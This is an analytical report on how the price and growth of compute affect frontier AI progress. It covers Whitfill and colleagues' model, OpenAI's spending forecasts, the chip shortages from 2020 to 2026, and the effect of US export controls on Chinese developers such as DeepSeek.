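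If compute becomes 5 per cent more expensive and the developer's budget grows as planned, it can buy 4.8 per cent less than it otherwise would. At fourfold growth it makes up that difference in 13 days, so it reaches every later level of compute 13 days late. If the price doubles, the developer can buy half as much and is six months late. In general,

*delay in years = log(new price ÷ old price) ÷ log(yearly growth of compute)*

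The value of *s* doesn't appear in this formula. If compute alone drives progress, reaching the same compute six months later means reaching the same capability six months later, however strongly capability responds to compute. Faster compute growth shortens the delay. Doubling the price delays capability by about five months if compute grows fivefold a year and about seven if it grows 3.3-fold.

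With λ/β at 0.95, the developer is only about three months behind just after the price doubles, because it still has all the algorithms it has already found. The lag then grows towards the full six months as the developer runs fewer experiments and ends up with worse algorithms than it would have had.

If compute growth falls from fourfold to threefold a year, progress slows by about a fifth. A 64-fold increase in compute takes 3.8 years instead of 3, and a time horizon that doubled every seven months takes almost nine months to double. After about two and a half years, the developer is six months behind, the same delay that a doubling of the price would cause, and it keeps falling further behind.

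Cost alone would cause that slowdown only if the price of compute rose by a third every year relative to the developer's plan, while the developer's budget grew as before. After three years, compute would cost 2.4 times what the developer had planned.

All these figures are based on the assumption that algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. The table compares this assumption with two others. In the middle column, researchers do two thirds of the work of improving algorithms and their number grows 1.6-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in an appendix. In the last column, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year whatever happens to compute.

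| Change, with compute growing fourfold a year | Algorithms depend on compute | They depend on compute and staff | They improve regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5% dearer | 13 days late | 11 days late | 7 days late |
| Compute twice as dear | 6 months late | 5 months late | 3 months late |
| Growth falls to threefold | Pace falls 21% | Pace falls 18% | Pace falls 11% |
| Compute stops growing | Pace fades towards zero | Pace falls 86% | Pace falls 53% |

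The choice of assumption matters little for a small price rise, which delays progress by a week or two in every column, but it matters a great deal if compute stops growing.

### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate, and that total compute would keep growing after 2030 at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

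If the old trend had continued, models would complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that point in 2033. Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after compute slows. The delay is two years for week-long tasks and seven years for month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability.

The forecast depends on compute growth slowing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that it will, because larger investments take longer to turn into working compute. A developer spending less than $30 million can rent chips almost at once. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. A new leading-edge chip factory, at around $300 billion of compute investment, takes four to five years.

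Long lead times can slow compute growth. Suppose a developer multiplies its compute by ten with each project, and investors won't pay for the next project until the last one is running. If a project takes two years, compute grows 3.2-fold a year. If permits add a year to every project, growth falls to 2.2-fold a year and the pace of progress drops by a third. Real developers avoid much of this slowdown by starting new sites before the old ones are finished, but they need investors who will pay for the next site before seeing results from the last.

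Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which considers all four plausible. In one, progress continues at its recent rate, and AI systems can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. In another, progress slows, partly because of hardware and energy bottlenecks and weaker returns for investors, and AI systems are more like useful assistants. Similarly, one of Whitfill and colleagues' two dates for month-long tasks is before 2030 and the other is after.

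### Do returns to compute stay the same?

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a curve in which each further doubling of compute lengthens the time horizon by less. It fitted the Llama and Qwen results slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. With this curve, week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. Diminishing returns lengthen the delay because a model needs more compute to reach any given time horizon, and more of that compute has to come from the years of slow growth.

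Evidence from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines results from many benchmarks into one score, favours the straight line. Cunningham and colleagues find that the score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and that this rate has been nearly constant over many orders of magnitude. Halving a model's training compute would lower its score by about 4.5 points, and cutting it by 5 per cent would lower the score by about a third of a point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

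Bengio and colleagues caution that scaling laws are regularities in past data and may fail at levels of compute that nobody has tried. The laws also predict technical measures of error, which need not match what customers value. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model's technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

Algorithms may also depend on compute more directly than Whitfill and colleagues allow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms cut the compute needed for initial training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the frontier, but only 1.5 a year for small models. Some methods seem to help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm is useless until the developer has enough compute to exploit it, so capability stops improving some time after compute stops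 growing. A shortage of compute would then keep developers from benefiting from algorithms they already have, as well as slowing the search for new ones.

### What the results of 2026 suggest

Progress has so far been faster than the forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Bengio and colleagues give a time horizon of about two and a half hours for the best models of 2025, at a 50 per cent success rate. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take six more doublings. Starting from mid-2025, that would happen around the start of 2029 at the old rate of seven months per doubling, and around the start of 2027 at the new rate.

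Part of the difference comes from how METR measures time horizon. The old set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

Even a time horizon that doubles every 109 days is growing much faster than one that doubles every seven months. On Whitfill and colleagues' figures, compute would have to grow about 25-fold a year for the time horizon to double every 89 days, and about 14-fold a year for it to double every 109 days. Training compute grows only about fivefold a year, so either something else must have sped up or the time horizon must have become more responsive to compute.

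One candidate is the extra training developers give a model after its initial training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a growing source of improvement. Another is using more inference compute for each answer. Whitfill and colleagues leave inference compute out of their estimates.

The effect of losing compute depends on what caused the faster growth. If all of it came from experiments that used compute, doubling the price would still delay progress by six months. If compute accounts for no more growth than it did before 2025 and the rest would have happened anyway, the delay would be only about two and a half months. In that case, a fall in compute growth from fourfold to threefold would slow progress by 9 per cent instead of 21.

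The results of 2026 can't settle the central claim, that slower compute growth causes slower progress, because compute was still growing quickly. They do show that the old ratio between compute and time horizon was a poor predictor of the next two years. If spending does slow around 2028, that will be a better test of the claim.

Time horizon is also a narrow measure of capability. METR's tasks come from software engineering and research and leave out common difficulties of real work, such as incomplete information and coordination with other people. Success drops quickly as tasks get longer. Bengio and colleagues report that models that complete half of two-and-a-half-hour tasks complete fewer than a quarter of four-hour tasks. Slower compute growth may therefore delay progress on other work by more or less than it delays month-long software tasks.

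### When AI does more of the research

Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out AI systems improving themselves ever faster without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues examine how close AI is to doing so. They estimate that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch index by 0.065 points. If each point makes AI research 9 per cent more productive, the better model adds almost 0.6 per cent to research effort, which in time makes algorithms almost 0.6 per cent more efficient. Each round of improvement is then smaller than the one before, so progress would slow without more compute or staff. The rounds would stop shrinking if each point made research 15 per cent more productive.

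The 9 per cent figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points by which models had improved since early 2025. They think the engineers very probably overstated the gain, so the true figure may be lower, but they also expect it to rise as models improve. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

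Below the threshold, the same feedback makes the effect of a compute shortage worse, because a model trained on less compute is less useful for research, so algorithms improve more slowly too. Above the threshold, progress could speed up even if compute stopped growing, and Whitfill and colleagues' formula would no longer hold.

### A model with weaker returns to research compute

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes an 18-month period in which this feedback is strong, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months. For a given level of capability, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, and halving it reduces the pace to 71 per cent of what it was.

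The table applies the same changes in cost and growth to both models from the start of the 18 months. For Whitfill and colleagues, it shows the full eventual delay.

| Change | Whitfill and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5% dearer | 13 days late | 8 days late |
| Compute twice as dear | 6 months late | 4 months late |
| Growth falls from fourfold to threefold | 18 months of progress take 22.7 | 18 months of progress take 19.6 |
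| Compute stops growing | Progress keeps slowing | 18 months of progress take 31.7 |

The two models roughly agree about a one-off price rise. They differ about slower compute growth because AI makes research ten times as productive over the course of Gan's scenario, so progress speeds up even on a fixed amount of compute. In that scenario, AI would still surpass human scientists if compute stopped growing, but about 14 months later.

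Gan assumes the square-root relationship and doesn't estimate it from data, but the result for a doubled price isn't very sensitive to it. If the elasticity of the pace to research compute were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the delay would be about two and a half months. If it were 1, so that halving research compute halved the pace, the delay would be just under five and a half months.

These delays assume that a developer cuts all uses of compute equally, but it could protect research by cutting the compute that serves customers. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 show that about 27 per cent of its compute spending went on serving paying customers. If compute became 5 per cent more expensive, a lab with that split and the same budget could avoid cutting research by reducing the compute for paying customers by about 18 per cent. If the price doubled, the lab would have to cut research and other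 uses by almost a third even if it stopped serving paying customers, and it would then have no sales to pay for the rest.

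## Has scarce compute held back frontier AI since 2020?

The best models kept improving at about the usual rate through the chip shortage of 2026. Chip shortages since 2020 should have slowed developers if progress depends on compute as closely as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, but most of the developers' complaints about them were about serving customers.

### How to tell whether research went short

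A developer short of compute for research might drop promising projects, ration compute among its researchers or finish models late. Its progress should also speed up when a large new cluster opens.

Rationing alone is weak evidence that scarce compute has held back progress, because any lab with more ideas than it can test has to ration its chips, and it will drop the ideas it rates lowest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab has 100 possible experiments that each need the same amount of compute, and expects the best to be worth 100 points, the next 99, and so on down to 1. If it can run only 80, it loses a fifth of the experiments but only about 4 per cent of the expected value. Real researchers can't rank ideas that well, and some discoveries come from experiments that looked unpromising, so the true loss would be larger than 4 per cent, though probably still less than a fifth.

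Customers also notice a shortage through usage caps, slow answers, outages and withdrawn products. These limit how much people can use existing models but don't necessarily hold back research.

### From GPT-3 to the shortage of 2023

OpenAI's GPT-3 is the clearest case of a large advance that followed a large increase in compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable connections inside it. GPT-2, from the year before, had 1.5 billion and almost the same design. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations on a cluster supplied by Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The researchers trained eight sizes of the model and found that the larger ones were much better at picking up a new task from a few examples.

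The cost of training also hurt the research. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, reports that a bug left some test questions in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. But a shortage of chips doesn't explain why OpenAI was the first to train a model like GPT-3. Google had been using its own AI chips since 2015 and could have trained one at least as early, so OpenAI's confidence that scale would work mattered as well.

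ChatGPT's success brought a wider shortage in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that he would love people to use ChatGPT less, because OpenAI didn't have enough chips. In September, Mark Liu, then chairman of the chip manufacturer TSMC, said his company could meet only about 80 per cent of its customers' needs. The bottleneck was advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

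Raza Habib, who ran the software company Humanloop, published notes that month from a meeting with Altman and later removed them at OpenAI's request. According to the notes, a chip shortage was delaying many of OpenAI's short-term plans. Customers were complaining about slow and unreliable service, and OpenAI couldn't widely offer longer inputs, custom versions of its models or the ability to read images. OpenAI had demonstrated image reading with GPT-4 in March but didn't start giving it to subscribers until September, partly because of safety testing. In November OpenAI stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers for about a month. In each case OpenAI had already built the model, and the shortage limited who could use it.

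One research team did run short of compute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been struggling for compute. *Fortune* later reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company's safety research also competes with model development for compute. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work got 6 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute. If developers protect the work that leads to new models, a shortage could therefore slow safety research more than it slows frontier progress.

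### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In October 2024 a Reddit user asked Altman why the next model was taking so long. He replied that OpenAI's models had become complex and that the company faced hard decisions about how to divide its compute among many good ideas. He was directly claiming that a shortage affected research, but he named no project and did not estimate the delay.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in stages in February 2025. Altman announced that the company had run out of chips, so subscribers paying $200 a month would get the model first. Those paying $20 waited about a week while OpenAI added tens of thousands more. The model was also expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers $150 for a million tokens of output, 15 times its price for GPT-4o. (A token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than a word.)

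OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4.5, so only the service was late. Training took between 1 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ operations, if Epoch AI's assumptions about the number of chips and the length of the run are right and the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. That is roughly 6 to 27 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. In *Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a video OpenAI published that April, the people who trained the model said that compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but that some kinds of data had become a tighter limit for GPT-4.5. Altman agreed that compute no longer limited the best model OpenAI could produce.

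GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI explained why in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). After its initial training, a model can improve further by practising on problems and learning from its successes. Developers had found that more of this practice gave more improvement per dollar than a larger initial run. But they hadn't yet learned to scale it up enough to use as much compute as GPT-4.5 had, and they had rivals to keep up with. OpenAI therefore applied it to a smaller model, so the size of the final run didn't limit GPT-5.

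This is good evidence that a better model doesn't always need a bigger training run. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could have managed with less compute overall, since final training runs account for only a small share of its research spending.

OpenAI also had a reason to keep GPT-5 small, since the model would have to serve hundreds of millions of people. Altman told reporters that August that the company had better models it couldn't offer because it lacked the capacity. A shortage of inference compute can therefore delay the public's access to frontier models even if research continues as before.

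### OpenAI had more compute every year

In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief published the company's computing capacity for 2023 to 2025, measured in power (Friar, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Epoch AI converted these figures into numbers of chips, using Nvidia's hardware specifications and assumptions about which chip models OpenAI rented.

| End of year | Capacity | H100-equivalents (estimate) | Revenue that year | Revenue per gigawatt |
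|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Friar argued that OpenAI's revenue would have grown faster with more compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. The steady $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt is consistent with that claim, but also with OpenAI spending its growing income on compute. Revenue doesn't have to follow compute so closely. Anthropic earned 40 cents per dollar spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Friar's claim is also about sales, and a company can sell more without making better models.

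OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of these years, including those in which it said it had too little. The record therefore can't show what happens when a leading developer's compute stops growing, or even grows much more slowly.

### Customers ran short in 2026

Many more people began using AI agents early in 2026. These programs carry out long tasks, such as writing software, and use far more tokens than a conversation does. OpenAI's service for software developers processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by late March, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times.

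The *Journal* also reported that OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, partly to free compute for coding and business products that would run on a new model. Friar said in an interview that the company was making "very tough trades" and not pursuing some things because it lacked compute. She didn't say whether she meant products or research. She was speaking to an investor, and OpenAI needed a great deal of money for data centres.

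From late March, Anthropic limited how much its customers could use Claude on weekday mornings, Pacific time. Some subscribers used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* The company also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions and lowered the default amount of thinking in Claude Code, its programming tool. In the 90 days to 8 April, its service for developers was up 98.95 per cent of the time and down for about 23 hours, while business customers often expect 99.99 per cent, or about 13 minutes of downtime. The software company Retool switched its agent to OpenAI's model because of the outages. In April, Microsoft's GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers for its coding assistant, according to an *Economist* article in Hindustan Times.

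Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher and co-founder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American that the companies would rather limit use than raise prices, so that everyone could still use the product. He added that, according to recent reports, perhaps 60 per cent of compute went to research and development.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that its customers bore most of the shortage. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its spending on compute for paying customers grew 2.3-fold, while its spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Some of that fivefold increase came from higher prices and from Anthropic's own staff using Claude, but the company was not depriving its researchers of compute to serve its customers. Paying customers' share of the total fell from as much as 44 per cent to 27 per cent. Anthropic says in its prospectus that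 customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute. It also warns that it may be unable to train competitive models if it can't get enough (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), but that warning concerns the future, and prospectuses routinely include such warnings.

### Researchers compete with paying tenants

The strongest report of rationed research comes from Google. In 2024 the company paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher who had left to found a start-up. Less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this in October 2026, in an article that Hindustan Times carried. People familiar with the matter also told the *Journal* that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process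 for dividing up compute, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI lab until August, was frustrated that long-term research got so little.

These accounts show that individual projects lost compute, but the chips went to other work that somebody at Google thought was more valuable. If that work was also research, the company's total research may not have suffered, though favouring short-term projects could harm it later. Google also has more compute than any other company, and could have given its researchers more by renting less to cloud customers such as Anthropic.

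SpaceX made a similar choice. Elon Musk told investors that the company had tried to move its inference elsewhere to free its own chips for training, but found no spare capacity on anything from the newest Nvidia systems to old H100s (Asianet Newsable, *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*). But SpaceX was short of training compute because it had rented so many chips to Anthropic and Google. Musk also had an interest in describing a shortage, since SpaceX rents out compute.

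Some of the shortage may have come from precautionary buying. Hindustan Times reports that companies signed contracts for more capacity than they needed because they couldn't be sure of getting it later. By late November there were signs of spare capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had noticed start-ups quietly trying to offload servers.

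Even so, frontier research may have been short of chips. According to IT之家, Musk said that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising for large, complete clusters suited to training. If he is right, start-ups could rent small clusters more easily, but the large ones that frontier developers need remained scarce.

### Demand for tokens and the chips to supply them

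Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) is the most careful public attempt to measure the shortage of compute for serving customers. It estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce and compares this with signs of demand.

Because leading developers keep their designs secret, Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter Chinese model that anyone can download. It assumed that the model ran on all 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of all AI compute, and gave each user at least 35 tokens a second.

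Chips can read all the tokens in a request at once, so reading speed depends mainly on how fast they do arithmetic. They write the answer one token at a time and must move the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters out of memory for each one, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds in a rack of 72 GB200 chips. One transfer can serve many users, so adding users lowers the cost of each token until arithmetic becomes the limit. With requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI put that point at about 870 users per rack.

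The simple theory overstated real speeds, so Epoch AI corrected it using 111 tests on Nvidia chips. The corrected estimate is about 400,000 tokens a second per rack, or nearly 11 billion across 27,000 racks. The newer GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion. Longer requests sharply reduce the total because the chips have more text to process and keep in memory.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI started from about 30 million software engineers worldwide, 47 per cent of whom use AI every day. If they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta do, or as some engineers at Apple may, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

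| Length of request, for a 1,000-token answer | Possible supply per second | Supply as a multiple of engineers' potential demand |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5 to 100 times |
| 25,000 tokens, typical for coding agents | 6 billion | 1.5 to 30 times |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.1 to 2.5 times |

Supply grows about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, judging by the tokens that Google and other providers process. At those rates, demand for requests of 25,000 tokens would overtake supply in four or five months at the high estimate and in just over three years at the low one. The estimate therefore supports Epoch AI's view that supply is likely to fall behind, but its range is too wide to show when.

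Epoch AI points out that nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models behind today's demand, and that price affects how much people use. The comparison also leaves out rapid gains in efficiency, which let small models do work that used to need large ones. It excludes 60 per cent of the world's compute and treats all the chips it counts as serving customers. Developers use many of those chips for research, so the shortage in service could arrive sooner than the table suggests.

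A shortage of tokens would affect research if serving customers became profitable enough for developers to move chips away from research. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, guessed in July 2026 that inference took about half or more of OpenAI's compute spending, up from a quarter in 2024. He thinks labs would rather spend on training, since they sell today's models largely to pay for better ones. At Anthropic, however, the share spent on serving customers fell.

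### Did capability slow down?

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no slowdown. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI had measured a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 as customers were running into usage limits, scored about 160, so the pace didn't drop after the shortage began.

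But the index is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress slows by about a fifth if compute grows threefold a year instead of fourfold. The index would then rise 12 points a year instead of 15, a shortfall of only about a point and a half after six months. Epoch AI's tables differ by a point or two from one edition to the next. Any effect might also be delayed, since a model released in September depends on earlier experiments.

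Comparisons between developers are also inconclusive. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents and Meta owned 2.3 million, while OpenAI rented 1.7 million. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents, and that Meta was still trying to catch up. But Google and Meta used much of their compute for other things, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that scarce compute didn't hold developers back.

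Anthropic's success is harder to explain by compute. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, compared with its own 1.9, and told investors about its lead in a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). But by October 2026, Anthropic had much more revenue than OpenAI. Although revenue isn't the same as capability, customers evidently didn't think OpenAI's larger capacity had given it the better product.

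xAI's history supports both sides. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and it opened a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis the following year. It said it used ten times as much compute for Grok 3 as for Grok 2, and when it released Grok 3 in February 2025 the model was close to the best available. A new developer could hardly have caught up so quickly without that cluster. But xAI later fell behind Anthropic despite building a still larger one. Compute seems to be enough to bring a competent team near the frontier, but not to keep it there.

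### Would more compute have made progress faster?

More compute would probably have sped up frontier AI, but ending the shortage might have brought progress forward by only months. If Anthropic had stopped serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 and given the chips that served them to its researchers, compute for research and internal use would have risen by 40 per cent, based on its spending figures. That is about three months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year, and it would have cost the company $16 billion in revenue. Doubling research compute would have brought progress forward by about six months in Whitfill and colleagues' model, and by less if data or good ideas were scarcer than compute, as the GPT-4.5 team thought some data was.

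More money couldn't have ended the shortage quickly. *The Economist* found that five big builders of data centres had tripled their capital spending since 2024, while about 50 of the largest hardware suppliers had raised theirs by only half. TSMC says a new chip factory takes two to three years to build, and suppliers worry that their plants will sit idle if demand falls.

Developers already hold some of the evidence that could give a better answer. Their records should show how long experiments wait for chips, which ones managers reject, and whether teams that lose compute produce fewer useful results. A lab could even divide some of its spare compute among similar projects at random and compare their results. No leading developer has published such evidence, and a company raising money for data centres has little reason to publish a result showing that extra compute achieves little.

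Outsiders could look for compute delays unrelated to how promising a developer's research is. The construction permits that Texas suspended in October 2026 may provide a few examples. If a site opens six months late because of a permit, researchers could compare the developer's next models with those of a rival whose sites opened on time. They would need to know how much of the missing compute the developer had meant for research and whether it rented compute elsewhere. With so few leading developers, even a careful comparison might take several years to show an effect of a few months.

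## What did chip export controls do to Chinese developers?

The US export controls that began in October 2022 are the nearest thing to a test of whether scarce compute slows AI progress. They made advanced chips harder to get and more expensive for Chinese developers, while American developers could buy as many as they could pay for. Chinese models have since stayed several months behind the leading models, but it is hard to say how much of that gap comes from the controls.

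### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data less than half as fast. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and began using performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. That ruled out the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a seventh of an H100's arithmetic speed. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the block that summer, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying it.

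In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has the H100's speed and more memory. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Buyers faced a 25 per cent tariff, and Nvidia could send China no more than half the number it shipped to American customers.

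Few chips arrived. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries only in August 2026, and each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter (Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to October, but then stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

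Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The 2023 rule barred exporting chips to other countries on behalf of Chinese companies but left unclear whether renting out time on a chip counted, and data centres for Chinese customers multiplied in Southeast Asia (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

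BIS moved to close this route on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if its chips will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power in one data centre or several linked ones. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running continuously, 750 H100s could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months, but would need 37 years for Grok 4's. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the rule will not fully apply until mid-February 2027.

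### How much compute China could get

There are estimates for each route, but they cover different years and can't be added up. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 how many AI chips he thought Huawei could make that year. The only figure for rental abroad is indirect. It is a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies of the sales Nvidia might lose under the new rule, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

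| Route | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 2024 |
| Huawei's own chips | At most 200,000 | 2025 |
| Licensed H200s | About 10,000 each for several large companies; 600,000 more in Hong Kong | Late 2026 |
| Rental abroad | $44 billion to $62 billion of Nvidia sales at risk | 2027 |

At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion of IT hardware per gigawatt, the sales at risk would equip roughly 1.5 to 2 gigawatts, about as much as OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. This is a rough comparison because some of those data centres may also serve other customers, but it suggests that rental mattered more than smuggling by 2026. The H200s in Hong Kong, which Beijing was holding back, would add about a third of OpenAI's end-2025 capacity.

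### How DeepSeek trained V3 on restricted chips

DeepSeek, a lab that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

Many people took this figure for the cost of building the model, but it excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek noted in its report. If final training runs take the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the total would be $25 million to $58 million, excluding staff costs. Buying the chips at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million.

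The saving came mostly from a design called a mixture of experts, which splits a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so

*6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

A model of the same size that used every parameter every time would have needed 18 times as many.

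DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. These round badly when a few values are much larger than the rest, so the engineers scaled the numbers in small groups and moved running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of its level with 16-bit numbers. A third method, multi-head latent attention, compresses what the model keeps in memory about the text so far, which mainly makes the model cheaper to run for users.

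DeepSeek needed a different remedy for the H800's slow connections. Because V3's experts sit on different servers, exchanging data would have taken about as long as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, in which each chip sends one batch of data while it works on another. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. This is the clearest case of the controls shaping how a developer worked, though slow links between servers are a problem for American labs too.

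The reported 2.8 million chip-hours is close to what ordinary scaling laws predict. Formulas based on those laws in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give 2.5 million for a model of this design. But other developers were using far more chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better.

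### V4, and what executives say about money

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. According to the model directory labindex, Pro uses 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ training operations. That is three times the total for V3, released 16 months earlier, or growth of 2.2-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. DeepSeek may have chosen to use its compute for other things, such as experiments or practice after the initial training, but slow growth is also what one would expect if it couldn't get enough chips.

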